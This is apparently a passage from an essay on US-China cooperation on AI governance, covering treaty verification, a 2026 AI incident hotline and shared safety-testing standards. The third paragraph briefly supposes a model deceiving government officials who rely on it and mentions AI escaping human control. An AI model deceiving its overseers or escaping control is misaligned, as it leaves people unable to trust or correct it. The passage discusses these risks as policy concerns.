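The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was more successful than the biological weapons treaty because it included verification. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's governments destroy 2,692 missiles. An AI treaty would be harder to verify than one on missiles but easier than one on biological weapons. Inspectors could count chips and find large data centers, but they would struggle to see what a data center was computing, and a finished model fits on a few disks.

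Fear of accidents can lead enemies to cooperate without trusting each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships. Chinese participants at a session in Shanghai suggested something similar for AI, with shared terms for describing incidents and tests that both countries recognize. In September 2026 the United States and China took a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It covers accidents in both companies and state programs, but only if the government concerned learns about them and chooses to report them. A government may instead conceal an accident, as the Soviet Union did after anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

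Fear of losing political control may be Beijing's strongest reason to adopt AI safety norms. Chinese companies already obey expensive content rules because those rules matter to the Communist Party. Graylin thought that Chinese regulators were unlikely to be interested in proposals about AI escaping human control, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Regulators could become more interested if a model deceived officials who relied on it, since a government that insists on controlling information has good reason to fear a system that misleads it.

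Common testing standards could reach both state-directed and market-funded laboratories. Several of the Chinese participants Graylin met voiced unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a standard would affect companies through their customers, since Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and foreign buyers could insist on models that had passed. It would affect governments through inspections, if they agreed to them. The main obstacle Graylin found was that the Chinese participants, though willing to cooperate, doubted that the United States would keep its agreements.
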